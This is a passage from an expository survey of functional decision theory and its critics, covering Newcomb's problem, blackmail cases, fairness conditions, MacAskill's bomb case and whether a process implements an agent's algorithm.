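When Bob reached a move he had not expected, he had to decide which of his beliefs about Ann to give up. An agent who faces a reliable predictor has a similar decision to make when she supposes an act that she does not expect to take. She can keep her beliefs about what the predictor has already done, or her belief that the predictor is accurate, but not both. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she keeps her beliefs about what the predictor did, whereas under functional decision theory (FDT), she keeps her belief that the predictor is accurate, because the prediction depends logically on the function that produces her act.

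### Does dominance favour the causal theory?

Whatever box B contains, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking box B alone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument only restates the causal rule. One act dominates another when it is never worse and sometimes better, given whatever we hold fixed, so every rule for constructing hypotheticals brings its own version of dominance. Causal theorists hold the contents of the box fixed. Functional theorists hold fixed how the prediction depends on the agent's function. If the predictor is perfect, one box then pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,000, so taking one box dominates. (Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an evidential version, but it just ranks acts by conditional expected utility, which is Jeffrey's rule under another name.)

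The functional version of dominance helps its supporters less than the causal version helps causal decision theorists. If the predictor sometimes errs, neither act dominates in the functional sense, so a functional agent has to compare expected payoffs. Causal dominance requires no probabilities and holds however accurate the predictor is.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, uses a story of Joyce's to show the appeal of causal decision theory. A psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a $1,000 bill. The Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Greene thinks accepting undoubtedly causes you to be $1,000 richer than if you had refused.

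A functional theorist can agree about that and still deny that you should compare your acts with the prediction held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares liken such a comparison to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A causal theorist can answer that the deposit happened on Friday, but whether the prediction was right is still open. That is a good reason to sort the possibilities by the deposit only if you already think a choice should be about what is still open. So the argument from causal dominance, though simple and certain, cannot persuade anyone who doubts the causal rule.

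Greene mentions a related principle that sounds more neutral, which is that you should choose an act now if you can tell that you would prefer it whatever full information showed. An evidential agent violates this principle, because she takes one box when box B is opaque but would take both whatever she saw inside. Someone who would take one box whatever she saw does not violate it.

### Suppositions the agent cannot believe

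A causal agent who finds $1,000 after taking both boxes thinks she would have left with nothing if she had taken only box B. If the predictor is perfect, she is imagining a case in which a predictor that never errs has made an error. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this contradiction the basic flaw in CDT. The same flaw appears in Death in Damascus, where her choice depends on imagining an escape she knows is impossible.

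A causal theorist can reply that a supposition used to make a choice need not be believable. The agent sets aside what she believes about her own act to find out what the act would change. The predictor's error is then a by-product of the supposition, like the small miracle in Lewis's closest worlds. Schwarz adds that when causal theorists suppose that the agent takes one box, they also suppose that her decision function returns "one box", so they do not have to imagine an agent whose body disobeys her decision function.

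Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their own hypotheticals are similar, since a functional agent who sees a full box imagines that it would have been empty if she had taken both boxes. They say that both theories use impossible hypotheticals, and that the difference is practical because functional agents end up richer. They also argue that determinism raises the same problem for both theories. If an agent cannot control her function's output because it could not have been different, then a deterministic agent cannot control her bodily movements either.

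A remaining objection is that the causal agent wastes information, because she uses the predictor's accuracy to forecast her winnings but ignores it when she compares her acts. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified functional theory, describes a predictor that runs the same prediction before and after the agent chooses. She expects the two runs to agree, but in her hypotheticals neither varies with her act. The post concludes that she cannot believe in reliable predictors of herself. This is too strong, since she can be certain that her act and the prediction will match. But leaving the match out of her hypotheticals can cost her money. The post cites Oesterheld and Conitzer, who in 2021 constructed a bet that a causal agent accepts even though she loses money on average.

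### Agents who would tie their own hands

An agent who follows CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) would often prefer to be a different kind of agent. Suppose she learns in advance that she will face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a 99 percent accurate predictor. If she does nothing, she will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If she could force herself to take one box on seeing a full one, she could expect $990,010. She would therefore pay up to $979,010 for a device that bound her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act as if you had, which costs nothing.

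An evidential agent would also pay to stay ignorant. Suppose the predictor foresees what she will actually do, with or without a blindfold. If she cannot see into box B, she takes only that box and expects $990,000. If she can see, she takes both boxes and expects $11,000, so a blindfold is worth $979,000 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something. A causal agent takes both boxes either way, so the argument does not affect her. An evidential theorist might answer that the economists' rule suits information that nobody else responds to, whereas this predictor filled the box according to what the agent would do with the information.

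A causal agent who could rewrite her own code would do so. She would then take one box whenever the predictor examined her after the change, but she would still take both whenever the prediction was made before it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, regard the inconsistency as rational.

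This position is coherent. Binding yourself in advance causes the predictor to fill the box, but acting later as if you had bound yourself does not change what is in it. A theory about which acts are best can imply that the best act available is to become someone who will not follow the theory. The argument from precommitment also does not support everything FDT recommends. FDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, when no causal agent could have bound herself.

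### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these arguments get their force from a further argument, that FDT agents get more of what they want. They suggest that a parent would be glad to hear that a daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from her in case she adopted it and did worse.

One of their examples is mechanical blackmail, a problem devised by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. She has now run it, and the agent has received the demand.

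Causal and evidential agents compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and they pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she targets them. A functional agent supposes that her function returns "refuse" when she receives the demand. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects such an agent to pay. An agent that pays always receives the demand and loses $1,000. An agent that refuses receives it with probability e, so she loses 1,000,000e dollars on average. Refusing is better when

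1,000,000e < 1,000

or when e is below 0.1 percent. If e is 0.11 percent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so a functional agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this figure as 0.011 percent, but refusing would then cost only $110.) If e is 0.09 percent, she refuses:

| | Average loss over all agents of this kind | Loss of an agent who has received the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
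| Refuses | $900 | $1,000,000 |

Refusing saves $100 on average, but it costs an agent who has already received the demand an extra $999,000. Functional theorists judge the theories by the average result, while Schwarz judges them by the result for an agent who has received the demand. He thinks a theory should give good results in each decision problem, however the problem arose, but he admits he cannot prove that this is the better test.

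### Fair problems

Causal theorists have long replied that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, so the wealth of one-boxers is no argument for taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that getting rich does not always show that someone is rational. A predictor could, for example, give money to everyone who always chose the act that came first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however she reaches that decision. Greene agrees that the predictor rewards one-boxing and not irrationality as such. He thinks people who judge rationality by what acts cause should accept that rational agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

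Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. Greene proposes a similar condition, that the rewards must not refer to the theory an agent uses. He compares a problem that breaks this condition to a trial in which someone poisons every patient given a flu treatment. The treatment would do worse than a placebo, but nobody would conclude it was ineffective against flu.

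Neither condition is enough to make a problem fair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The functional agent always loses, while a causal agent may win. The game seems unfair even though the punishment depends only on what players do. We could compare the functional agent's result with that of a causal agent who plays against a copy of herself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

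Schwarz objects that the definition also relies on the disputed notion of dependence. If "depends" means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best in fair problems. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the same complaint in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that each theory does best at getting the kind of utility it counts as relevant.

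### Acts or theories

Greene tries to avoid this circularity by treating decision theory as an experimental science, like pharmacology, where a researcher varies the treatment and controls for everything else. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could vary either the act or the theory people follow. If she varied the act and held fixed everything the act does not cause, people who took both boxes would get $1,000 more. If she varied the theory, starting early enough to affect the prediction, people whose theory favoured one box would usually get the million. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary, and not necessarily about expected utility.

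He prefers to vary the theory that people follow. If two people have the same goals, abilities, information and luck, he thinks it would be odd for the more rational one to do worse. His method also answers Bentham's Bulldog's objection that agents who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) do best in the smoking lesion problem because people who refrain from smoking are healthier on average. If an experimenter made people follow EDT, just as many would have the lesion, and the only effect would be that they lost the pleasure of smoking.

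Greene's experiment supports FDT only up to a point. If the prediction came before the agent was born, her theory cannot have affected it. Greene says an experimenter would then be testing whatever produced the agent, not her own rationality. He also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) denies that a theory's success shows that the acts it recommends are rational. He distinguishes a standard of success from a procedure for meeting it. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure makes an agent richest. The answer depends on the world, the agent's brain and who is asking. MacAskill himself uses rules of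 thumb, since nobody could do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires. In Newcomb's problem, a parent who already knew what was in the boxes would hope that his daughter took both.

He proposes to judge everything by its effects, including acts, characters and rules. If people can tell what kind of person someone is, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to be. This proposal covers most of the cases that motivate FDT, but a disposition gets no credit under it if it arose too late to influence anyone.

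Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that there was a clearer standard: the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities she had before she observed anything. MacAskill objected with an example. Suppose you initially thought you would prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By the prior, he argued, you should still choose avocado. Demski responded that a policy can take into account what you learn. If you initially gave avocado a 60 percent chance of being your favourite, always choosing avocado would get you your favourite 60 percent of the time, while choosing whichever you turned out to prefer would get it every time. The best policy according to the prior is therefore to choose hummus if you prefer it after tasting both. Choosing by the prior differs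 from choosing by what you now know only when someone else has responded to what you would do with the information, as predictors and blackmailers do.

### Schwarz's blackmail and procreation cases

Schwarz gives a simpler blackmail case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts extremely reliably who will pay, and you are certain that you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT tells you to refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed.

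FDT recommends refusing here only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the calculation used for mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer must wrongly target fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

Schwarz thinks another way to design agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins is to change what they want. A proud agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay. In his version of the twins' dilemma, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own looks at the total years served. If she stays silent, the total is two years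 if her twin is silent and ten if her twin confesses. If she confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence therefore dominates, so a causal agent stays silent. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says that problems like that practically never arise.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such cases are common. In their example, ten people each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote, and voting costs $1,000. Functional agents who know that they reason alike all vote. A causal agent votes as long as she thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that the other nine will, so causal agents can succeed too, although their theory gives them no reason to expect even that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore overstate the requirement when they say that causal agents will stay at home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote.

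In Schwarz's other case, a man wonders whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while an agent with the same father who follows CDT has none and lives better. The case is awkward for the success argument, because an engineer who built the son to follow CDT would not have changed what the father did.

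A reader replied in 2019 that if fathers and sons always chose alike, the story would need an endless line of miserable fathers, since a first father would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant only that they usually choose alike, and that he saw no statistical sense in which functional agents do better. Whether they do better depends on which agents are compared. Causal agents live better if every agent's father followed FDT, but most causal agents were never born if each agent's father followed the same theory as the agent. Without a finished definition of fairness, it is hard to say which comparison counts.

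### The bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you. If she predicted that you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

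FDT recommends taking Left. If your function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb. Returning "Right" costs $100, while returning "Left" carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, so Left has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which he considers one of the most basic requirements on a decision theory. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should take the act with the highest payoff.

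Demski replies that the predictor's error rate shows that the story could have gone differently. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the outcomes that process could produce. Across those outcomes, agents who take Left save $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. Schwarz, discussing his own blackmail case, denies that how you came to be in a situation generally matters to what you should do in it.

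Other defenders say you cannot tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so you know you are the real person. He adds that a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to the real person. A commenter on LessWrong replies that if you can tell the difference, knowing which one you are may affect your choice, and the simulation would then be a poor predictor of what you will do. The commenter accepts that FDT works badly for purely self-centred agents, but says he would care about the person outside the simulation.

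*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the bomb to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if he expects it to pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. A company that never pays therefore loses its data only if he attacks it by mistake. The post treats that loss as a downside of a good policy. It argues that critics judge the one bad case while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" probably can't settle which of them is correct.

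Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which nobody gains from the sacrifice. A predictor with 99.9 percent accuracy puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if it predicts that you will painfully cut off your leg thirty years later. You have now been awake for thirty years, and FDT tells you to cut off the leg. The case has the structure of Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000 and no driver to repay. Someone who would pay the driver because she owes him her life can consistently refuse to cut off her leg, but someone who would pay because people who pay get rescued has to explain why she would refuse.

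*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes a compromise. Everyone agrees that it can be good to commit in advance, so you could commit now to always doing whatever you would have wanted to be committed to. MacAskill's story left unclear whether the predictor foresaw what you would do on seeing the bomb, and the post revises the story so that it did. A person who has made the general commitment then takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, and she can admit that the act is irrational.

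This view keeps FDT's recommendations but gives up its claim about rationality. The reason for making the commitment is causal, so it does not cover predictors who examined you before you committed. The post answers that nobody has yet modelled real people closely enough for this to matter. Its author thinks the original functional theory is closer to the truth than this view.

### When does a process run the agent's algorithm?

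All these cases assume that FDT gives definite advice. MacAskill doubts this, because the advice depends on whether the predictor runs either the agent's algorithm or something that represents it, and most ways of predicting people involve neither. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only your nationality. FDT then seems to treat the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation, and to recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested functional theorists could accept this. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of the theory's original motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

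He also argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly between similar cases. Suppose a brain condition makes people take one box and also, by some mechanical route, causes box B to be full. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone checks for the condition and fills box B if it indicates that you will take one box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. We can construct a series of cases between these two, with increasingly sophisticated intermediaries, and somewhere in the series a tiny difference must reverse FDT's advice.

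His deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing abroad, but the same function if its meaning is reversed. The machines themselves do not determine which description is right. If we instead allow any mapping between physical states and symbols, too many things may count as running the agent's algorithm. Some process in the US economy might happen to match it, and the agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice.

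*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right once we assume that agent and predictor depend on the same function. MacAskill's question is what makes that assumption true. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to do without a general answer. Its agent decides in four steps:

1. It calculates what a causal agent would do and how much it would expect to get. This is the default.
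2. It looks for processes in the world that match its own decision process once it relabels the inputs and outputs, using ordinary methods such as reading code, testing many inputs and checking a predictor's record.
3. For each match, it finds the policy with the highest expected utility, assuming that the other process follows the same policy, and allows for the chance that the match is not real.
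4. It adopts the best such policy if this beats the default.

The two calculators match, because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's output into the other's. The economy is excluded because nobody has found a match there that an agent could use. The post also accepts the sudden changes in advice. Its agent takes both boxes against a predictor who knows only nationalities, and usually against a shrewd human judge, but takes one box against a full simulation. If the agent became able to detect when it was inside the simulation, it would take one box there and both boxes outside.

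The rule works as intended only if step 1 uses the beliefs of an agent who expects to take both boxes. Suppose instead that the predictor is perfect and the agent is already sure that it will take one box. The agent is then sure that box B is full, so by the causal calculation in step 1, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000. No match can yield more, so the agent takes both. Step 3 also assumes that a matching process would have followed a different policy if the agent had, which causal theorists deny.

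Another proposal in the LessWrong discussion is to ask whether knowing one program's output would help you work out the other's. Suppose your twin's programming language differs from yours only in swapping capital and small letters. You can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so if your program cooperates, your twin's does too. You can apply this test without a view about what symbols mean. But it requires deriving what follows if your program returns a given act, and spurious proofs can mislead agents that rely on such derivations.
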